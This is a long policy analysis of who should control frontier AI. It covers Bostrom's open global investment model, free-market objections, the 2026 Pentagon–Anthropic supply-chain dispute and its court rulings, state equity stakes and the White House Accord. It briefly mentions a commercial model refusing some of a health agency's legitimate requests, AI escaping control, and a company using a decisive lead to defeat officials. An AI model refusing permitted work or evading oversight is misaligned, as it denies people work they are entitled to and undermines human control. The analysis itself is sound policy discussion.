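The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for today's AI than for AI that would give its owner a decisive lead. Nuclear weapons have almost no peaceful use, while companies use Claude mainly for ordinary work such as writing software. Today's models look more like nuclear power, which private companies can own under strict supervision. An AI that could disarm other countries would be much closer to a weapon, and it would be strange to let four founders direct it because of the class of shares they held. Someone could therefore reasonably accept private ownership now and reject it later. But AI might gain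 that ability quickly, and its owners would probably know before anyone else.

### Which constraints would survive a decisive lead

Private AI companies have to obey the law, keep their customers and staff, and worry about rivals. Their defenders argue that these constraints make them more accountable than they look. A decisive lead would weaken nearly all of these constraints.

Advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, Moran reports, but lawsuits are slow. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to \$18 billion over children's safety, according to The Straits Times, after resisting shareholders who had raised the issue for years. An intelligence explosion could be over before a comparable case reached court. Also, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not ordinary citizens, can sue a Delaware public benefit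 corporation for neglecting its public purpose.

Companies also try to shape the law. Ackerman describes a bill, drafted with Anthropic's backing, under which regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than \$1 billion of damage. A threshold can be reasonable, since regulators cannot examine every product, but it matters who sets it. The law would seriously constrain a company as long as the government could enforce it, but a company with a decisive lead might be able to resist.

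Customers have some influence over Anthropic now because they could move to a competitor. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If Anthropic had a decisive lead, no competitor would offer a comparable product. The company might not need customers at all if it could earn more by using its best AI itself.

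Rivals would, by definition, no longer constrain the company. One benefit is that it could not use competition as an excuse for haste.

Employees would keep some influence for longer. Anthropic had about 5,300 of them in September 2026, and it is hard to use a project that depends on thousands of people to do something most of them think monstrous. They can refuse, resign or tell the public, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. As AI takes over their work, refusals and resignations will do the company less harm. Telling the public would still be useful, but only if someone outside the company could act on the warning.

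The constraint most likely to last is that these companies rent much of their computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend \$111 billion on Google's cloud services, \$110 billion on Amazon's and \$31 billion on Microsoft's, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by Mowshowitz. A company that runs its AI in other companies' data centres can lose access to that AI, at least until it builds its own data centres or the AI finds a way to run elsewhere. But Google also owns a large stake in Anthropic and competes with it to build the most advanced AI. If Google cut Anthropic off, the lead might pass to Google, whose managers are no more answerable to the public than Anthropic's.

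## What is the case for widely owned companies under government regulation?

Bostrom's open global investment (OGI) model is an attempt to avoid leaving AGI either to private companies that answer to a handful of founders and directors or to a national project that answers to one government. Companies would keep developing AGI under their home country's laws, but people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them, and the home government would promise not to take them over. Bostrom offers this as one option to compare with others and doesn't claim much confidence in it.

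### How the model works

The main example in the August 2025 version of Bostrom's paper is a single American company he calls AGI Corp. Its shares trade on a stock exchange, and private investors, pension funds and states' sovereign wealth funds can buy them. Even governments the United States considers rivals may buy shares, up to perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. Bostrom would also like charities with a duty to humanity as a whole to own a significant part of the company.

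Every share earns a portion of the profits, but the number of votes depends on its class.

| Class | Votes per share | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Anyone in the world |
| B | 10 | Citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI |
| C | 1,000 | Founders and other key parties from those countries |

The numbers are illustrative. The share classes are meant to let countries gain influence by cooperating. For instance, the United States might offer class C shares to countries that join it in restricting chip exports to a rival.

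As regulator, the host government can forbid a product, vet the company's staff to keep out spies, or stop development until the company meets safety standards. Bostrom doubts that written rules could keep up with an intelligence explosion, because they take time to draft and many decisions would be one-off judgements. He therefore suggests that officials might meet the company's leaders regularly or work inside the company.

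In return for these powers, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. In case the promise is not enough, Bostrom suggests ways to make it harder to break. The company could put intellectual property in holding companies abroad, and keep data centres and copies of the model weights in several countries. It could also set its American data centres to run only while enough foreign governments keep sending them signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from four, six countries would have to stop sending them to shut the data centres down.

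Current American law is far from this. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block foreigners from buying a controlling interest in an American company, and sometimes a large minority stake. It can also limit foreign shareholders' voting rights and access to information.

### One company or many

The model has two versions, and Bostrom stays neutral between them. In OGI-N, several companies compete, much as they do now. In OGI-1, governments help one company get far ahead. They could subsidise it, restrict its rivals' access to chips, allow it to buy its competitors, or refuse to license anyone else.

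The choice between competing companies and a single leader depends on how dangerous AGI is. If AGI resembles earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. But if it could escape human control, a single leader's freedom to slow down may matter more than those benefits.

OGI-1 could thus create a decisive lead on purpose. Wide ownership also matters most in this version, because there are no competitors to limit what the company does. In OGI-N, cautious investors could buy shares in every competing company and profit whichever one won, but they would still have only a small vote in the winner.

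### Why rely on property rights

Bostrom gives three arguments for widely owned companies under government regulation. First, established property law may hold up better under strain than a new institution created for AGI. Second, wide ownership would give powerful people a personal reason to defend the company, offer rival states a share as an alternative to racing, and spread the gains. Third, companies and governments might accept the plan because it is close to the current arrangement.

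The argument from property law rests partly on America's record of breaking international agreements. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on the atomic bomb during and after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. Britain then built its own bomb at great expense. Even when the Senate has ratified a treaty, American courts will follow a later act of Congress that contradicts it.

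Private property has stronger protection because the constitutional right to just compensation extends to foreign owners, who can enforce it in American courts. But Bostrom acknowledges that in 1935 the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, let the government cancel clauses that promised payment in gold, and that emergency laws allow the government to freeze or seize foreigners' assets.

One of Bostrom's examples also counts against his argument. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, then took the land after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled this an illegal taking and awarded the Sioux \$100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. Bostrom uses the case to show that treaties are unreliable, but it also shows that courts may enforce property rights a century late, and with money instead of the property itself.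 A foreign government that bought shares to have a say over AGI could likewise end up with late compensation instead of influence.

### Compared with the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom models a national project on the Manhattan Project. Such a project would need a great deal of public money, and most current investors and AI executives would dislike it. Only the government could veto a dangerous plan within it, whereas a dangerous plan at AGI Corp would need the agreement of both the company and its regulator. Replying to readers, Bostrom called this "something of a dual veto structure". The second veto adds protection only if the company and the government remain independent of each other, which becomes less likely if officials work inside the company.

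An international laboratory like CERN would probably be fairer to the rest of the world and more acceptable to other great powers. Bostrom worries most about security, because espionage would be hard to prevent in a project with staff from many countries. The laboratory would also be slow to set up and might not keep pace with companies.

Intelsat, a treaty organisation in which member states owned shares in a satellite network, is closer to his own model because its members expected a return on their investment. He thinks other countries might prefer an AGI version of it to an American company because it would have more dignity and its profits might escape American tax. But governments would have to negotiate a treaty and find the money. Private citizens also could not invest, so fewer influential people would have a personal reason to resist an American takeover.

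None of these arrangements would stop anyone from starting a competing project. The Soviet Union and its allies built their own satellite system, Intersputnik, alongside Intelsat. If one AGI project is safer than several, governments would have to suppress the others under any of these arrangements.

### Is it fairer than a national project?

The United States has only about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, which weakens the case that a US government project would be more democratic than a company. Bostrom compares the government project and the company using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

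To calculate it, line people up from poorest to richest and plot the share of the total that the poorest 10 per cent own, then the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. If B is the area under this curve, then

Gini = 1 − 2B

Suppose every American has an equal stake in the national project and nobody else has any. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of humanity, then rises in a straight line to 1. The region beneath it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B is 0.021 and the Gini coefficient is 0.958.

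Bostrom estimates that the Gini coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. He starts from the figure for all wealth, 0.89, and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other assets. The coefficient would be 0.91 if 9 per cent of humanity held equal stakes and the rest held none. The open company is thus less unequal than the national project, but both leave most people with almost nothing.

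This comparison is about money, though Bostrom also applies it to influence. His share classes would make influence far more concentrated. If founders held one share in every thousand, all class C, and everyone else held class A, the founders would have 1,000 votes for every 999 held by everyone else. If they held one share in a hundred, they would have 91 per cent of the votes.

The table assumes that the founders are a tiny group and that the remaining votes are spread like share ownership in general. The last row treats a coalition the way Bostrom treats the United States.

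| What is shared out | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| A US project, in equal stakes for all Americans | 0.96 |
| Shares in the open company | 0.90–0.92 |
| Votes in the open company, if founders have half | 0.95–0.96 |
| Votes in the open company, if founders have 91 per cent | 0.99 |
| A joint project of the US and the European Union, in equal stakes for all their citizens | 0.90 |

The open company loses its advantage over the national project when its founders control it. Even 0.95 is too generous, because founders who hold a majority and vote together win every vote, so the other shareholders' votes have no effect. Anthropic's listing left its founders in control, so it brought the company closer to Bostrom's model in who receives the profits than in who makes the decisions.

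The national figure also understates inequality, as Bostrom points out. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman was not told about it while he was vice president. Americans would not have equal influence over a secret AGI project just because their government owned it. The Gini calculation is a good reply to the claim that a national project is fair to humanity, but it cannot show whether a few founders or a president would have less arbitrary power.

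Taxes might spread the money further. Bostrom expects governments in many countries to tax investors' gains and spend the revenue on their citizens. But he concedes that tax on the company would go mainly to the country where it is based, so the United States would receive the most.

If AGI becomes as valuable as some people expect, how the money is divided may not matter much. Bostrom imagines an investor with 1,000 galaxies who gives away a thousandth of them, enough to give every living person ten solar systems. He does not rely on this, since the investor might not be so generous and many people care about having more than others. But the richer everyone is, the more the argument for wide ownership depends on control, which is the model's weakest point.

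### Three lines of criticism

When the paper appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, one reader objected that Donald Trump had made American guarantees worthless to foreign governments. Bostrom replied that foreigners still buy American assets, and that the interest rate on 30-year government bonds is not high by historical standards. He argued that if investors trust America's financial promises more than its other promises, that is a reason to build on the financial ones. This is a reasonable reply, but the interest rate shows only that lenders expect to be repaid, and a government can pay its debts on time and still take over a company.

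Another reader pointed out that investors have weaker legal protection in China. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. That is true, but Chinese developers are only months behind, so an arrangement that works only in America would leave out some of the most important companies.

Others think the model does too little, since it has no specific defence against an AI that escapes control or a company that uses AI to seize power. Bostrom replied that every model has these problems, and that under his, either the company or the government could refuse to go ahead. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed, arguing that a halt to development would address the danger directly by preventing superintelligence from being built. Bostrom thinks AI is more likely to be aligned than shut down. His paper takes no position on whether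 to develop AGI, so someone who favours a halt has little reason to accept OGI as a substitute.

The arrangement could also become permanent. Bostrom intends it for the period before superintelligence, after which wiser advisers might help design something better. But the owners of the most valuable company in history would be in a strong position to block reforms that reduced their power, and nothing in the model requires them to give up control.

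The third criticism is that Bostrom's model would have bad side effects. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected that it would reward founders and early investors for having increased the risk of catastrophe. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth \$1 billion because he did not want to add to that risk. Anthropic's value has since risen about 1,750-fold, although early investors gained less than that because the company issued new shares.

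Bostrom thinks that society should generally not confiscate money from people who followed the rules of their time. It could instead blame them or tax them more heavily, for example with an extra 10 per cent on incomes above \$1 trillion. Rates close to 100 per cent would amount to confiscation and make the model unworkable. His reply addresses fairness to investors better than it addresses incentives, because more people will take risks with everyone's lives if they expect to keep most of the profits. Another reader suggested making developers liable for near misses and requiring them to insure against that liability, which would discourage recklessness without taking shares from anyone.

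### The free-market case against government control

Adam Thierer makes a broader argument for private companies in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He thinks they all assume that AI is too important to leave to competition.

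Thierer describes markets as a discovery process. Nobody knows in advance which designs and business models will work, so firms try many and customers reject the failures. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and innovation would slow. He would address the risks with taxes and regulations that apply broadly.

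Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, in *Government AI is a terrible idea*, adds that a state that owns shares in the companies it regulates has a reason to favour them over start-ups, and may have to bail them out. He would fix the tax code if AI companies pay too little to the public. *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, gives examples of political interference. The French government used its stake in the carmaker Renault to prevent factory closures, and the Trump administration used a veto over US Steel to keep an Illinois plant open.

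Thierer's argument favours OGI-N over OGI-1, because a government that subsidises one company and obstructs the rest is choosing the winner, even if it owns no shares. The discovery argument is also much weaker once somebody has a decisive lead, because it depends on customers having alternatives. The case for private control then has to rest on distrust of governments rather than on the benefits of competition.

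Bostrom and the free-market critics also disagree about public stakes in AI companies. He would welcome state investors because a public that owns part of the company is less likely to resent it, and Kalash similarly thinks small non-voting stakes could give the companies political cover. Bloomberg fears such stakes would corrupt regulators. That risk is probably smaller for a foreign pension fund than for the American government, which would be both shareholder and regulator.

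### Would a promise not to nationalise hold?

The United States could easily promise today that it will never nationalise an AGI company. If that company gained a decisive lead, keeping the promise would mean leaving a private board in charge of something that could defeat the US armed forces. The government would be most tempted to break the promise when the company mattered most, and by then the politicians who made it might have left office.

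Bostrom recognises this danger. Defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts, but AGI companies would employ few people for their size, and voters might blame them for unemployment. He hopes that wealthy shareholders would defend the company instead. They would be a powerful lobby, since the richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held in the country. But the government could divide the shareholders by compensating Americans generously and foreigners late or not at all. Foreigners are the people the promise is particularly meant to reassure, and they have the least influence in Washington.

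American politicians are also becoming more interested in government ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would take half the equity of the largest ones. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), the government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions. President Trump has said that a government stake in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", Bloomberg reports. Sanders's tax would break a promise not to confiscate shares, but a small stake that a company offered voluntarily would not. Kalash argues that nationalisation usually begins with stakes, subsidies and vetoes rather than outright seizure. A promise that forbids only seizure would still allow all three.

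The Constitution would still require the government to compensate the owners. At Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, that would cost about a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. A government that believed national survival was at stake could borrow the money. The requirement would therefore do less to deter a government acting out of fear than one seeking financial gain.

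Data centres and keys held abroad would be harder to ignore than a promise because they don't depend on anyone's goodwill. The government might never permit them for that reason. It would have to let other countries switch off America's most powerful technology, and accept more places where a thief could steal the weights. If it later seized the company, it would still have a copy of the model and whichever domestic data centres it could restart.

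Even a promise that was kept might not satisfy a rival state. Bostrom expects that the host government may restrict sales of the most capable AI to other countries. China could own a fifth of AGI Corp and still face an American military with AI that China is not allowed to buy. Bostrom admits that shares are "certainly not enough" to make rivals abandon their own projects today, though they might reduce the urgency. A credible promise of compensation could satisfy an investor who wants a return, but a government that fears domination would need limits on how the United States could use AGI, such as the arms control agreements and non-aggression pacts that Bostrom suggests adding to the model.

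## Can a company keep the lead if its government wants control?

A government that has promised not to nationalise an AI company can still control much of what it does. The government can order products from the company, stop buying from it, restrict where its technology goes or ask for shares. The US government used or threatened several of these measures in 2026. Anthropic's refusal to give in is the best test so far of how well they work.

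### The legal levers and their limits

The Defense Production Act of 1950 probably gives the president his strongest existing power over an AI company. It lets him make a company accept defence orders and fill them before anyone else's. It is unclear whether he could force a company to supply something it does not sell, such as a model retrained without its usual restrictions. The regulations normally let a supplier refuse an order for a product it does not offer, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override this. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

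The president can do much less without a law that authorises him to act. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because Congress had passed no such law.

It is simpler for the government to refuse to buy from a company, since it may choose its suppliers. Two laws also let the defence secretary exclude a company as a "supply chain risk", which also stops other contractors from using its products in certain defence work. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains exposed military systems to attack.

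Under export controls, a company needs a licence to send certain technology abroad or to share it with foreigners inside the country. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended these controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it announced in May that it would drop the rule. A similar rule could stop a company from running its best models in foreign data centres, but it would not let the government choose what the company builds.

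The government can classify what a company produces under a defence contract, but generally not research the company does for itself. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret whoever produces it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI. It could also require a licence to train or release a frontier model, though it has not done so. A licence requirement would let the government veto any developer's frontier model.

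### Anthropic's two restrictions

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to \$200 million. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them.

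In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of its AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged respectful emails and draft contracts for three months. Meanwhile the disagreement became public. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put the new clause in every AI contract.

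Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how Claude could be both a danger to the military and indispensable to it. The government did not carry out the second threat, so nobody knows whether the Act allows such an order.

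Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

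Hegseth's order was the most dangerous of these measures. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide much of Anthropic's computing power and also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If they had taken the order literally, they would have had to drop either Anthropic or the Pentagon as a customer.

### Two courts, two answers

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under both laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March.

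| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
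| Emergency ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Left it in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that no law authorised Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Michael had written the memo justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth announced it, and had called Anthropic "hostile" in it. Two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. He had also warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued that the real danger was that Anthropic might secretly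 alter a future version.

Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products. She found that the company had not shown that he lacked the authority.

The appeals court in Washington disagreed. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating its design. Anthropic might have a good motive, but Section 4713 does not require a bad one. He wrote that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

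Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforces restrictions officials dislike, even lawful ones applied in good faith. The National Law Review article raises a similar concern about ordinary software, where a supplier that can cut off customers who don't pay or change a program with an update might also count as a risk. Since every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, the ruling could give the Pentagon grounds to exclude any of them.

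The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin noted that no one in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and that the ban came a day after Amodei's statement. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy, so the cause must have been the company's refusal to accept the clause. The scale of the response is better evidence than the timing, because Anthropic refused the clause and voiced its criticism in the same week. A contract dispute explains why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems, but not why the agency that regulates housing finance had to stop using it or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated work. The appeals court had to judge only the narrower exclusion.

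On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that companies could otherwise face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

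By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Other agencies may still use Claude, and Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider ban (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026).

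### Who should decide how a powerful model is used?

Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said the president and the American people would decide, "not unelected tech executives".

The department also has a practical argument for control. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them for permission if it needed an exception to a restriction. Soldiers cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone during an attack. The military also cannot fully check what a supplier has trained into a model. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In 2025 the Centers for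 Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and it needed Anthropic's help to fix this. Lin found no sign of malice, but an agency can lose access to something it needs even when nobody intends harm.

Amodei agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two restrictions by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

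A company's stronger argument is about reliability. Developers usually know their product's failures better than the buyer does, and other manufacturers also refuse to sell products for uses they consider unsafe. Whether the law allows too much surveillance is a political question, and a chief executive has no special claim to answer it for the country. But a clause that permits all lawful uses does not leave the answer to voters either, because in practice government lawyers would decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a court might not hear of it for years.

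A refusal amounts to a veto only if the buyer has no alternative. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Anthropic's refusal therefore delayed the military somewhat and perhaps left it with a somewhat worse product. If Anthropic had a decisive lead, the same two restrictions would let a private company decide what the US military could do, and Hegseth's accusation would be much closer to the truth.

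### The move towards state stakes

The government is also considering taking stakes in leading AI companies. Trump confirmed this on 5 June 2026, saying that through such stakes the public "essentially becomes a partner". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a report that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that would let Americans share in the profits. In July Altman reportedly proposed that all the leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

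At recent valuations, 5 per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI alone would be worth about \$150 billion. By February 2026 the government had committed about \$10 billion to all its corporate stakes, mostly to Intel. Even so, a 5 per cent stake would give the government little formal control over a company whose founders hold most of the votes. The companies would also give up far less than the half of their equity that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

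Informal pressure may matter more than votes. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. About two weeks later Trump announced that the government would take about 10 per cent of the company, and said he had suggested the deal to Tan himself.

On 23 November Trump said he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. The news site Semafor reported that he was considering one anyway. A stake in Nvidia could give the government more influence over frontier AI than a stake in any single developer, because most developers train on Nvidia's chips.

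Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares Michael Bloomberg's worry that a government cannot be neutral towards companies it partly owns. Trump himself owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. Earlier governments usually bought stakes in companies during a war or crisis and with lawmakers' approval, as in the bank rescue of 2008. DeHaven says Congress did not approve the present programme, and he expects Democrats, who will control Congress from January 2027, to investigate it.

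AI companies can still refuse the government's demands, so this is not yet soft nationalisation in the full sense. Anthropic refused and was worth about \$1.75 trillion nine months later. Intel was in a weaker position, and its chief executive agreed to the government's proposal within days of the president demanding his resignation.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to set up internal controls and hire outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it morally binding.

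Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. One of them, Michael, wrote the memo against Anthropic and now works on ways for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The broadcaster CNA reports that the group gave itself a term of 120 days at its first meeting, on 15 October. That term would end in mid-February 2027.

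The companies and officials met again on 3 December and set dates for the first steps. CNA (2026) lists them from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will monitor their alignment, including whether they access other computer systems in unexpected ways.
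- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

All of these steps are voluntary. The companies choose their own standards, and the board review is only an aim. The published milestones include no penalty for missing a date.

Existing law still applies, and Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The commission can sue companies that deceive the public, so a company that announced a safeguard and never used it might be liable even though the Accord is not binding. A company that wants government contracts or export licences may also find it hard to refuse when the government asks for a voluntary promise.

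### What companies can do in return

Companies' greatest advantage is having knowledge the government needs. In April 2026, less than six weeks after Trump said "we don't need it, we don't want it", Anthropic announced a project that would use its new Mythos model to defend computer systems against hackers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company briefed senior officials before the release and later gave government partners access. By mid-April White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei. News reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use the model.

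The government's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic limited power. The Pentagon needed months to remove Claude, which is one reason Trump threatened Anthropic with consequences if it refused to cooperate during the transition. But OpenAI was ready to take Anthropic's place. Competition among AI companies weakens each company's position against the government, and a decisive lead would end that competition.

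Companies can also lobby, though they don't always want the same thing. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, funded Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic has backed a rival group that wants stricter rules. The industry was more united when it felt threatened. Technology trade associations, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of former military leaders filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. Anthropic still lost, which suggests that such support matters less when judges think national security is at stake.

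An American company's weakest threat is to move abroad. It could not easily take its staff and data centres with it, and the government could use export controls to keep the model weights in the country. American export rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so the company might have trouble replacing its computers. An ally with plenty of electricity might welcome the company, but would probably not want a serious quarrel with the United States. The company could more credibly threaten to build its next data centre abroad, since it could do that without leaving.

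### Is a private lead different from a government lead?

For now, a company can keep the lead even if its government wants control. Anthropic kept its restrictions, courts stopped the most damaging punishment, and the company had enough private customers to do without the Pentagon's business. A government laboratory could not have refused the government in the same way.

The difference would shrink as the lead grew. A government facing a decisive lead would have far more reason to use every power it has, and judges might be less willing to stop it. When the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed "relatively contained" harm to Anthropic against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The government's interests would count for much more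 in that comparison if a decisive lead were at stake.

Rapid AI progress might help whichever side acted first. Anthropic got its first court order in 17 days, which is fast for a court. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as it does now, developers would make nearly six months of today's progress in that time, and more than seven years' worth in the roughly nine months the litigation has lasted. A president who took over a company's data centres during such a period could gain most of the benefit before any court made him return them.

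A company might escape government control only if it pulled ahead before officials understood what it had. Developers can keep their best models private, and the warnings that Michael's group is designing mainly concern breaches and misuse, not sudden jumps in capability. But the company would still need electricity, chips and data centres on some government's territory. To keep control against that government's wishes, it would have to turn its lead into power very quickly, perhaps by making officials dependent on it or by defeating them.

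A private American lead is therefore best seen as one that the US government has chosen not to take or has not yet noticed. The choice between a company and a government still matters because it determines who makes the everyday decisions about training, safety and release, and whether anyone independent can object early on. But people who prefer a company because they distrust the government should not expect the company to stay independent once its lead is decisive. A government that took over would depend on the company's engineers, at least until AI could replace them, so the result would probably be a partnership in which the government had the final say.

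## What is the national-security case for a US government lead?

If the US government would probably take over a company's decisive lead anyway, it might do better to run the project from the start. The usual argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will decide which countries have military power.
2. China will compete for the lead and could win it.
3. A private company cannot stop a determined state from stealing its model weights.
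4. Only a government can lawfully command so powerful a weapon.
5. Therefore the US government should lead.

The first two premises support a US lead, but they don't show that the government should build the AI. Someone who accepts both might want American companies to lead instead. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that Dario Amodei, who runs one of those companies, has written that AI could give the United States and its allies "robust military superiority". The case for a government lead depends on the third and fourth premises.

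### Three versions of the proposal

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he predicts that a government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay private and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. After the most dangerous period, they could sell civilian versions, as Boeing did when it followed its bombers with the 707 airliner.

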